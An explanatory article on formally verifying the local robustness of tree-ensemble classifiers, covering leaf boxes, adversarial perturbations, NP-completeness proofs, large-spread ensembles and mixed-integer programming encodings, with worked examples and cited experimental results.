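# Verifying the local robustness of tree ensembles, and what robustness violations around test points show

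## Tree ensembles, neighbourhoods and robustness violations

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two most common kinds. Both suit tabular data, where each record is a fixed list of features, such as the duration, size and packet count of a network connection. Tree ensembles are used, for example, to filter spam and to detect malware and intrusions.

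A tree ensemble can classify a record correctly but give a different answer after a very small change to it. The change may come from measurement noise or from someone trying to get past the model, such as a spammer who edits a message until the filter lets it through. Test accuracy does not reveal this weakness because it depends only on the model's answers at the test inputs themselves. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) found that gradient boosted trees and random forests were both extremely easy to fool on a handwritten-digit task, despite their competitive accuracy.

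A robustness verification tool either proves that all inputs within a chosen distance of a test input get the same prediction, or finds one that gets a different prediction. With real-valued features there are infinitely many such inputs, so the tool cannot check them one at a time. A proof is still possible because a tree ensemble divides the inputs into a finite number of regions and gives every input in a region the same output. The number of regions can be enormous, which makes the search hard in general.

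### How a tree divides the input space

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for example x1 ≤ 0.55. An input goes left if it meets the condition and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf. In a classification tree, the leaf holds a class or a set of class probabilities, and in a regression tree it holds a number, as Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. Some trees test several features in a single node, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) note in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that standard libraries normally use one-feature tests.

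One-feature tests cut the input space at right angles to its axes, so the pieces are boxes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the box of each leaf by walking down the tree. The root's box is the whole input space. Suppose that a node tests whether feature t is at most η. The left child inherits the node's box, except that the interval for feature t now ends at η. The right child inherits it with the interval for feature t starting at η. All other intervals stay as they were. At the bottom, each leaf has a box of the form

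B = (l1, r1] × (l2, r2] × … × (ld, rd]

with one interval for each of the d features. The round bracket excludes the lower limit and the square bracket includes the upper one, because an input that lies exactly on a threshold goes left. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the boxes of a tree fill the space without overlapping.

The tree's output is constant inside a box and jumps to the neighbouring leaf's value at the edge. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts this finite set of boxes with the continuous decision boundaries of neural networks. The boxes make verification easier, because computing the output at one point gives the output for the whole box. However, methods that search for violations by following a gradient don't work, because the output has no slope to follow.

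### How ensembles combine their trees

A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained separately, each on a random subset of the training data. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. Boosted trees are usually shallower, often with a depth between 2 and 10, and there are more of them.

These differences in training matter little once training is over. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write both models as one function,

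f(x) = p(t1(x) + t2(x) + … + tB(x)),

where B is the number of trees and p is a final processing step. For a random forest p divides by B, and for boosting it can leave the sum unchanged. Dividing every class score by the same positive number does not alter which class has the highest score, so a verifier can handle both models in much the same way.

With two classes, the predicted class is often just the sign of the sum. Boosting libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM may first pass the sum through another function and compare the result with a threshold. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires only that this function is increasing, so that a higher sum always moves the prediction towards the positive class.

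Some forests count votes instead of averaging scores, and *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) treats the two rules separately. The rules can pick different classes. If three trees give class A probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, class A loses the vote two to one but wins on the average, which is about 0.57. A robustness proof therefore applies only to the combination rule the verifier modelled.

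An input reaches one leaf in every tree. All inputs that reach the same combination of leaves lie in the intersection of those leaves' boxes, which is also a box. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, use this fact to search over combinations of leaves instead of points. Like a single tree's output, the ensemble's output is constant inside each box and can change only at an edge, but the ensemble's boxes are smaller and far more numerous.

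### An example with three trees

A small ensemble with two features shows how this works. The class is the sign of the sum of three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −2 if x1 ≤ 0.55, and otherwise +0.5.
- Tree 2 gives +1.5 if x1 ≤ 0.45, and otherwise −1.
- Tree 3 gives −0.5 if x2 ≤ 0.58, +0.3 if x2 is above 0.58 and up to 0.75, and +1 if x2 is above 0.75.

The trees have two, two and three leaves, which makes twelve combinations. Three of them are impossible, because no input has x1 above 0.55 and also at or below 0.45. The other nine combinations correspond to nine boxes, with these sums:

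| | x1 ≤ 0.45 | 0.45 < x1 ≤ 0.55 | x1 > 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 > 0.75 | +0.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.58 < x2 ≤ 0.75 | −0.2 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| x2 ≤ 0.58 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −1.0 |

The point (0.50, 0.50) lies in the bottom middle box. Its sum is −2 − 1 − 0.5 = −3.5, so the model assigns it to the negative class. Only the two upper corner boxes belong to the positive class.

### Neighbourhoods and violations

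To ask whether a prediction survives small changes, one first has to say which changes count as small. Most work on tree ensembles uses the L∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest movement in any single feature. The neighbourhood of an input x at distance ε is then

N(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′i − xi| ≤ ε for every feature i}.

In an L∞ neighbourhood, all features may change at once, each by at most ε. With two features, the neighbourhood is a square with sides of length 2ε. Kantchelian and colleagues also cover distances that count the changed features or add up the sizes of the changes. The L∞ neighbourhood is convenient because it is a box, so a verifier can check whether it overlaps a leaf's box by comparing intervals one feature at a time.

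The size of ε can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the features. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a study of network intrusion detectors, Zaro (2026) measures ε after taking logarithms and standardising each feature. An increase of 0.2 on that scale roughly doubles a typical feature in its original units.

A model f is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the neighbourhood N(x, ε). If some x′ in the neighbourhood gets a different prediction, this is a robustness violation and x′ is a counterexample. The new prediction is not necessarily a mistake, because the true class may also change within the neighbourhood.

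For the point (0.50, 0.50) with ε = 0.10, each feature can range from 0.40 to 0.60. This square touches all three columns of the table but only the lower two rows. The largest sum in these cells is −0.2, so the prediction stays negative throughout the square and the point is robust.

Checking the trees separately would have given the wrong answer. Within the same square, tree 1 can reach +0.5, tree 2 can reach +1.5 and tree 3 can reach +0.3, for a total of +2.3. But tree 1 reaches its highest value only when x1 is above 0.55, and tree 2 only when x1 is at or below 0.45, so no input gives both. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with three trees and a majority vote. A small change to the input can flip either of two trees but never both at once, so the majority vote stays the same. An ensemble can therefore be robust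 at a point where some of its trees are not.

At ε = 0.30 both features range from 0.20 to 0.80, so the neighbourhood overlaps all nine boxes. The largest sum is now +0.5. One counterexample is (0.60, 0.76), where the trees' outputs sum to 0.5 − 1 + 1 = +0.5.

Somewhere between these two values of ε the point stops being robust. The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, marks the place:

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

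For a tree ensemble, r* is the distance from x to the nearest box with a different class. The L∞ distance to a box is the largest gap, across all features, between x and the box's interval, where the gap is zero if x lies inside the interval. From (0.50, 0.50) to the upper left box, the gaps are 0.05 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, so the distance is 0.25. The upper right box is equally far away, so r* = 0.25.

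This value is a limit, because an input with x2 exactly equal to 0.75 still falls in the middle row, where the sum is negative. The point is therefore robust at ε = 0.25 but not at any larger ε. The distance formula in Chen and colleagues' paper does not account for this detail, while the 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues adds the smallest floating-point step when a change has to cross an open edge. The two conventions give practically the same distance, but they can give different robustness results for a neighbourhood that ends exactly on a threshold.

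### Stability and the correct label

The definition of local robustness above does not mention the correct answer. A model that assigns every input to the same class satisfies it everywhere and is useless, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Robustness*. They call an unchanging prediction stability, and they reserve the word robustness for a stricter property. For an input x with true label y:

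- f is stable at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x, ε).
- f is robust at x if it is stable there and f(x) = y.

Their 2024 paper states the second property as a single condition, which requires f(x′) = y for every x′ in the neighbourhood. The two versions are equivalent because x belongs to its own neighbourhood.

Other papers use the words differently. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define "robustness against noise" without reference to the true label. The later paper on their tool, *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), defines robustness as keeping the correct prediction. Chen and colleagues avoid the distinction by assuming that the model's original prediction is correct. Definitions also need a rule for ties. Ranzato and Zanella let a classifier return several classes with equal scores. In one of their examples, changing pixel brightness by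 at most one unit turns a clear 7 into a tie between 2 and 7, and they count this as a successful attack.

The percentages a paper reports depend on which definition it uses. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test points correctly, and is stable at 80 of those 90 and at 7 of the 10 it gets wrong. Its stability is 87%, and its robustness in the stricter sense is 80%. Ranzato and Zanella also use the 10 correct but unstable points to measure the model's fragility, the 7 wrong but stable points to measure its vulnerability, and the 3 wrong and unstable points to measure its breakage.

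Verified accuracy is the usual summary of a verification experiment. It includes the correct label and also depends on what the tool managed to prove:

verified accuracy at ε = (number of test points that the model classifies correctly and the tool proves robust at ε) / (number of test points).

In the example, a tool that ran out of time on 5 of the 80 points would report a verified accuracy of 75%. Verified accuracy cannot exceed the true share of correct and stable points, which cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. A low verified accuracy may therefore reflect a fragile model, a weak tool or a short time limit.

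### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is any procedure that looks for a counterexample without covering the whole neighbourhood. When it succeeds, the result is certain, because anyone can run the model on the point it found. The size of the change is then an upper bound on r*. Verification works from the other side. It yields either r* itself or a lower bound, meaning a distance within which no counterexample exists:

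proved lower bound ≤ r* ≤ size of the smallest change found.

In the three-tree example, an attack that returns (0.60, 0.80) shows that r* is at most 0.30. A verifier that proves robustness at ε = 0.10 and then stops shows that r* is at least 0.10. The true value is 0.25. An attack that returns nothing establishes neither bound.

An attack can easily find nothing even when counterexamples exist. At ε = 0.26, counterexamples take up only about 1.6% of the area of the neighbourhood of (0.50, 0.50), so twenty random draws would miss them all about 73% of the time. With hundreds of features, counterexamples can occupy a far smaller share of the neighbourhood.

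Methods that estimate a slope change a feature by a tiny amount, compare the model's outputs and move in the direction that looks most promising. They have a more basic problem, which is that the estimated slope can be zero and give them no direction to follow. At (0.50, 0.50), for example, the nearest threshold is 0.05 away, so any smaller change leaves the sum at −3.5.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show that a weak attack can make a tree ensemble look much more robust than it is. They attacked XGBoost models on cybersecurity data and averaged the accuracy under attack over a range of ε, which gave an index between 0 and 1. On a set of phishing web addresses, an attack called ZOO, which estimates slopes, left the index at 0.980. The model's accuracy without any attack was 0.981, so it looked almost perfectly robust. Square Attack, which tries random changes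 and keeps the ones that help, lowered the index for the same model to 0.362. In a separate test, raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. The experiments used a few hundred test points and a single run each, but the gap between the two attacks is too wide for that to explain. The index of 0.362 is itself an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it further.

Successful attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on a boosted model for handwritten digits with 200 trees per class, and compared the size of the resulting changes with the exact minimum needed to alter the prediction. Their own method found changes 2.07 times as large as necessary, and three earlier attacks found changes 4, 8.36 and 13.93 times as large. Each attack produced genuine counterexamples, but taking the size of its changes as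 the model's safety margin would overestimate that margin by the same factor.

A verifier has to account for the whole neighbourhood. A sound verifier never reports a proof of robustness for a point that has a counterexample. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Time is limited in practice, so *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists three possible outcomes for an exact search: a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. If the search times out, the point may or may not be robust. Urban and Miné add that some tools are sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that uses real numbers where the actual software uses floating-point numbers.

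Zaro's intrusion detectors went through both kinds of test. The models were a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees. A violation meant that a malicious connection fell below the detection threshold. Several attacks had little success, including one that tried values just above and just below the trees' split thresholds inside the neighbourhood, since the output can change only there. Even at ε = 0.5, both models detected more than 99% of the altered connections. This result alone could have meant either that the models were robust or that the attacks were poor.

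Zaro then ran an exact search on a sample of the connections. At ε = 0.5, it proved that the random forest would still detect at least 98.8% of them and XGBoost at least 99.3%. Over all runs, which also covered ε = 0.2, the search found 55 counterexamples and left 49 connections undecided. Some of the undecided cases timed out, and in others the solver returned a supposed counterexample that the real model still detected.

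These models held up much better than the ones Rajhans and Khawarev attacked, but the two studies allow different changes. Rajhans and Khawarev limit only the size of the change, whereas Zaro lets the attacker alter only 42 of the 82 features. The protected features include those that describe the server's responses. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' tests use protected features, but has not checked.

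## What has been proved about the difficulty of the search

Inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same output, so a verifier can check combinations of leaves instead of infinitely many inputs. Chen and colleagues call a combination valid if at least one input in the neighbourhood reaches all of its leaves. A counterexample exists exactly when the leaf values of some valid combination sum to the other side of the decision threshold. K trees with at most n leaves each have at most n^K combinations.

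With more than two classes, the same question applies to each rival class separately. Chen and colleagues take the trees of the predicted class and those of the rival, reverse the sign of one group, and check whether the total can change sign. If each class has K trees, each check is a two-class problem with 2K trees.

An exhaustive search must end because the number of leaf combinations is finite, but it may take a very long time. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Researchers have studied when a verifier can find the answer without checking every combination.

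### A single tree

In a single tree, each leaf is a combination by itself, so the verifier finds r* by computing at most n distances, one for each leaf with a different class.

A tree from the 2024 paper by Calzavara and colleagues can serve as an example. It has two features and four leaves:

- If x1 ≤ 10 and x2 ≤ 5, the score is 0.2.
- If x1 ≤ 10 and x2 > 5, the score is 0.8.
- If x1 > 10 and x2 ≤ 8, the score is 0.3.
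- If x1 > 10 and x2 > 8, the score is 0.6.

Suppose a score of at least 0.5 means the positive class. The input (9.1, 0.1) has a score of 0.2, so it is negative. Reaching the leaf with 0.8 requires raising x2 by 4.9. Reaching the leaf with 0.6 requires raising x1 by 0.9 and x2 by 7.9, so the L∞ distance is 7.9. The leaf with 0.3 is 0.9 away, but it does not count because it is also negative. The minimal adversarial perturbation is therefore 4.9.

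If the program stores a separate box for every node, this takes O(nd) time, which is at most proportional to the number of nodes, n, times the number of features, d. Chen and colleagues reduce it to O(n). Each step down the tree changes only one interval, and the gap for that feature can only grow, so the program can keep a single box and a running maximum. Their printed pseudocode starts the smallest distance found so far at 0, which would make every answer 0. It has to start at infinity. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) extend the O(n) method to norms that add up changes across features by subtracting the affected feature's old contribution and adding its new one at each step.

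### Why ensembles are harder

In an ensemble, the choice of a leaf in one tree limits which leaves are available in the others. This makes the problem NP-complete.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether a counterexample exists is such a question, because a program can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

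Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the search is NP-complete by translating a standard problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true".
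2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. Exactly one path through the tree corresponds to a false clause.
3. The leaf at the end of that path gets the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves get +1.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, the sum is m. Otherwise, the sum is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The ensemble therefore gives a positive sum for some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

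This proof is about the whole input space, but the argument also works in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so choosing a small ε does not remove the difficulty. If an input x has the value 0.5 for every feature, all variables are false, and any increase in a feature makes its variable true. Every neighbourhood of x therefore contains an input for every possible assignment. If the sum at x is negative, x is robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

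The search for a counterexample to robustness is NP-complete. Papers often say this of robustness verification in general, but a point is robust when no counterexample exists, and nobody knows whether every robust point has a short proof that a program could check quickly. Other searches in tree ensembles are also hard, including the search for glitches, the subject of *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025).

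Each tree in the 3-SAT proof has only three tests and four leaves, so the problem remains NP-complete even when each path is limited to three tests. For stumps, which are trees with a single test, the difficulty depends on the norm.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that the robustness of an ensemble of T stumps can be verified in O(T log T) time under the L∞ norm. The method groups the stumps by the feature they test. Under this norm, each feature can take its worst value regardless of the others, so the method sorts the thresholds for each feature and finds the worst partial sum.

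Norms such as L1 and L2 limit the combined change to all features, so a large change in one feature leaves less room to change the others. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that verifying ensembles of stumps is NP-complete under such norms. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues describes verifying stumps as hard for arbitrary norms, which is too broad because it is not hard for L∞.

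### What NP-completeness leaves open

NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time. Whether P = NP is an open question, and if it is true, a polynomial-time algorithm for verification exists. Even if P and NP differ, the time required might grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential function.

Researchers used to rule out this middle ground by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), which gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Arguments that verification needs exponential time can therefore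 no longer rely on the hypothesis. The refutation does not automatically produce a faster verifier, because translating a verification problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger, which may cancel out the gain.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to search, and they report acceptable running times for their own exact method, which uses mixed-integer programming. Calzavara and colleagues are more pessimistic, and wrote in 2023 that complete verifiers are "inherently bound to fail in the general setting". A verifier failed on some inputs in their experiments, but no one has proved that this must happen with trained models.

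### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues describe the search more precisely as a graph problem. Each leaf whose box overlaps the neighbourhood becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges only join leaves of different trees. A valid combination is then a clique of K nodes, one from each tree, meaning that an edge joins every pair of them.

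In the three-tree example from the previous section, with ε = 0.10 around (0.50, 0.50), the leaf of tree 3 for x2 above 0.75 is out of reach, which leaves two nodes per tree. Edges join all pairs of nodes from different trees except the +0.5 leaf of tree 1 and the +1.5 leaf of tree 2, which no input can reach together. That missing edge excludes the impossible total of +2.3. The graph has six cliques, and the largest sum among them is −0.2, so the point is robust.

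A clique guarantees only that its boxes overlap in pairs, but a valid combination needs a point that lies in all of them. Boxes that overlap in pairs always share such a point, though this is not true of most shapes. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs but have no point in common. The result for boxes can be proved one feature at a time. Let L be the largest lower limit among the intervals that the boxes allow for a feature. Every other interval overlaps the one that starts at L, so every upper limit is above L, and the values just above L lie in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box.

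The argument can treat the neighbourhood as one more box, so that the common point lies inside it. This works only for the L∞ norm. Suppose instead that x is (0, 0) and the total change across both features may be at most 1. One leaf needs x1 above 0.8 and another needs x2 above 0.8. Each leaf can be reached on its own and their boxes overlap, but reaching both would take a total change of more than 1.6.

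The property also reduces the computation needed for the search. The program combines the leaves of the first two trees, discards the pairs that do not overlap, and replaces each remaining pair with the box where they meet. It then combines these boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and repeats this for each remaining tree. At each step it compares a leaf with one box rather than with every leaf chosen so far. After the last tree, the remaining boxes correspond exactly to the valid combinations of leaves. Stopping the merging early gives a bound instead of an exact answer.

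### How large the bound is

From the graph, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the time that exact verification takes:

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

Here K is the number of trees, n the largest number of leaves in a tree and d the number of features. The term n^K is the maximum number of ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The other term comes from a known result about graphs of overlapping boxes, but counting thresholds roughly explains it. The ensemble contains at most K(n − 1) tests, so it cuts each feature into at most K(n − 1) + 1 intervals. With d features, there are at most (K(n − 1) + 1)^d cells, and the output is constant in each cell.

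Verification therefore takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that explaining a tree ensemble's prediction can also become tractable when the number of trees is fixed. But for ensembles of linear models, explaining a prediction is intractable even with two models.

A polynomial bound can still be impractical here, because the fixed number is the exponent. The table shows both terms for four boosted models from Chen and colleagues' experiments, leaving out constant factors and assuming that every tree has as many leaves as its maximum depth allows.

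| Dataset | Trees (K) | Leaves per tree (n) | Features (d) | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 64 | 10 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| diabetes | 20 | 32 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 256 | 28 | about 10^722 | about 10^145 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 16 | 784 | about 10^1204 | about 10^3532 |

The worst-case bound is a poor guide to how long a particular model will take. Only the breast-cancer model has a bound small enough for a computer to work through every case, yet Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method took an average of 0.06 seconds per input on the diabetes model. It averaged 23 seconds on the MNIST model and 68 minutes on the HIGGS model, although the bound for MNIST is more than a thousand orders of magnitude larger than the one for HIGGS.

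*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that, in practice, verification time still grew with both the depth and the number of trees, either exponentially or as a large polynomial. On Ionosphere, a small dataset, depth had no clear effect.

### Large-spread ensembles

Instead of looking for a faster search, one can train a model that is easy to search. In 2023 Calzavara and colleagues proposed large-spread ensembles, which obey a restriction on their thresholds. If two different trees test the same feature, with thresholds v and v′, then

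|v − v′| > 2ε.

A feature that can move by up to ε in either direction covers a range of length 2ε. If its thresholds in different trees are further apart than this, no two of them can lie in the range, so changing that feature can affect the path through at most one tree. The paper gives an example with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 in three trees and a maximum change of 2. The thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart that the feature can cross only 12 from a value of 14, and only 17 from 16. The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close, so from 11 the feature can cross either one, though only by moving in opposite directions.

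Such conflicts cannot occur in a large-spread ensemble, because the changes that flip different trees involve different features. An attacker can make all of these changes at once as long as the total stays within the limit, so a verifier can check the trees separately and combine the results. This method gave a wrong answer in the three-tree example. Two trees there test x1 with thresholds only 0.10 apart, so the ensemble meets the large-spread condition only for ε below 0.05.

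For an odd number m of trees that decide by majority vote, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class, using the single-tree method.
2. Sort these changes by size and take the (m + 1)/2 smallest, which is just enough for a wrong majority.
3. Compute the size of the combined change. The point is robust if this exceeds ε.

The size of the combined change is the largest of the individual changes under the L∞ norm and their sum under L1. For any of these norms, the whole procedure takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes. It also works for L0, which counts the changed features, but the condition is much stricter. No two trees can use the same feature, because a changed feature may move by any amount.

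### Boosted trees and the choice of norm

Picking the trees whose votes flip with the smallest changes relies on every tree having one vote. In a boosted model, some trees contribute more to the sum than others. In the single-tree example above, a change of just over 0.9 raises the score by 0.1, while a change of just over 4.9 raises it by 0.6. Which change is better for an attacker depends on the other trees.

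This problem does not arise with the L∞ norm, because changing one feature does not reduce how much another can change. Calzavara and colleagues (2024) find the most harmful leaf that an allowed change can reach in each tree, then add up the effects. If the total is too small to change the prediction, the point is robust. This check takes O(N) time.

For norms with a shared budget, the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up to exactly G. Each number s becomes a stump with its own feature, which outputs s if the feature is above s and 0 otherwise. The features start slightly above zero, the L1 budget is G, and the prediction changes if the sum of the outputs reaches G. Moving a feature past its threshold uses slightly less than s of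 the budget and adds s to the sum. The starting values are so small that the attacker can reach a sum of G but not G + 1, so an attack succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to exactly G.

The paper includes L0 among the NP-hard cases, but this is doubtful because its own algorithm for L0 appears to run in polynomial time. The running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the number of features that may change, and this last number never needs to exceed the number of features in the model. For L1 and L2, the running time of the corresponding algorithm depends on the size of the budget after scaling it to a whole number, so the algorithm can become slow when the calculation needs many decimal places. Rounding makes it faster and keeps it sound, but some robust points may then fail the check.

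### The cost in accuracy

Calzavara and colleagues first tried to obtain large-spread forests by selecting trees from an ordinary random forest. Finding a subset of a given size that meets the large-spread condition is NP-hard, and in their data every pair of trees violated the condition. They therefore select trees with few conflicts and then move the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts.

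The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees at the largest ε tested. A prediction counts as robust here if it is both correct and stable. Some results are ranges because the verifier for ordinary forests could not decide some inputs within one second.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
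| Fashion-MNIST (two classes) | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| MNIST (digits 2 and 6) | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On the two image datasets, the forests became much more robust and lost little or no accuracy. The results were worse on the security datasets. On Webspam, robustness rose by one percentage point while accuracy fell by nine. Smaller forests of 25 trees lost at most two points of accuracy on any dataset, but they were usually less accurate to begin with.

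Boosting removed most of this loss of accuracy. The 2024 method enforces the restriction during training. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use another one too close to it. For the L∞ norm, the large-spread boosted models matched the accuracy of ordinary ones to two decimal places on all three datasets tested. On Webspam at ε = 0.0006, accuracy was 0.97 for a boosted model of 101 trees, compared with 0.85 for the large-spread forest. For L0 and L1, accuracy fell by at most three points. Robustness did not always improve, and on Fashion-MNIST with the largest L1 budget it fell from 0.72 to 0.66.

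Verification was much faster for large-spread ensembles in most cases. For the MNIST forests in the table, the large-spread verifier decided every test input in 129 seconds in total. SILVA, the verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 inputs undecided, with a limit of 60 seconds per input. For boosted models of equal size on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.015, the large-spread verifier took 4 seconds for 500 inputs, and SILVA took 3,448 seconds. But an ordinary ensemble can also be easy to verify, even without a guarantee. On MNIST at ε = 0.01, SILVA took only 1 second for the ordinary boosted model, while the large-spread verifier took 13 seconds for the large-spread one.

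The guarantee applies only to models trained in this way, and only up to the ε chosen in advance. A larger ε leaves less room for thresholds. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it at ε = 0.015, and at most five at ε = 0.1. The L∞ experiments in the two papers go no higher than ε = 0.03, so they do not show how much the restriction would reduce accuracy at larger distances.

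## Tools that give exact answers

Exact tools are sound and complete. They are designed to rule out many combinations of leaves at once instead of checking each one. Some translate the question into an optimisation problem or a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Others split the neighbourhood into smaller and smaller boxes until the answer is clear in each one.

### Mixed-integer programming

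Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the nearest counterexample into a mixed-integer program and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The goal in such a program is to minimize a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers.

Every distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable, which is 1 if the test holds for the input and 0 if it does not. The three-tree example has four tests:

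- p1 stands for x1 ≤ 0.45.
- p2 stands for x1 ≤ 0.55.
- p3 stands for x2 ≤ 0.58.
- p4 stands for x2 ≤ 0.75.

Every leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. With the leaf's output in brackets, these are a1 (−2) and a2 (+0.5) for tree 1, b1 (+1.5) and b2 (−1) for tree 2, and c1 (−0.5), c2 (+0.3) and c3 (+1) for tree 3. For the point (0.50, 0.50), which belongs to the negative class, the program is to minimise the distance z subject to these constraints:

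| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The tests agree with each other | p1 ≤ p2; p3 ≤ p4 |
| The input reaches one leaf per tree | a1 + a2 = 1; b1 + b2 = 1; c1 + c2 + c3 = 1 |
| The leaves agree with the tests | a1 = p2; b1 = p1; c1 = p3; c2 ≤ p4 ≤ 1 − c3 |
| The class changes | −2a1 + 0.5a2 + 1.5b1 − b2 − 0.5c1 + 0.3c2 + c3 ≥ 0 |
| z is at least the change in each feature | 0.05p1 + 0.05(1 − p2) ≤ z; 0.08(1 − p3) + 0.17(1 − p4) ≤ z |

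The first row encodes the fact that a value at or below 0.45 is also at or below 0.55, and likewise for x2. Without this row, the solver could set p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, a combination no real input can produce. The sum would then be +1.5, and the solver would report a counterexample at a distance of 0.10, although none exists at that distance.

The last row gives the distance. The feature x1 has to fall by 0.05 to make p1 equal to 1, and rise by 0.05 to make p2 equal to 0. The other feature has to rise by 0.08 to pass 0.58 and by a further 0.17 to pass 0.75.

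Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first drop the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier. In the example, the smallest z is then about 0.129, with p4 at about 0.71. Allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, so r* must be at least 0.129, which already proves that the point is robust at ε = 0.10. To find r*, the solver tries both whole values of p4. The constraints have no solution when p4 = 1, and the smallest z when p4 = 0 is 0.25, so r* = 0.25.

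The solver doesn't need to branch on the leaf variables. Once the test variables are whole numbers, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too, so Kantchelian and colleagues made them continuous.

The program finds the minimal distance, so one run gives the answer for every ε. The program also adapts easily to other norms. For L1, the solver minimises the sum of the two distance expressions instead of the larger one, which gives 0.30 in the example. L0 adds a fixed amount for each feature that changes, and L2 uses squared distances.

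Users can also exclude impossible inputs. For example, K yes-or-no features might encode one category, such as a network protocol, so exactly one of them must be "yes". If pi is 1 when feature i is "no" and 0 when it is "yes", the constraint is p1 + … + pK = K − 1. Without it, the nearest counterexample might be a connection that uses two protocols at once.

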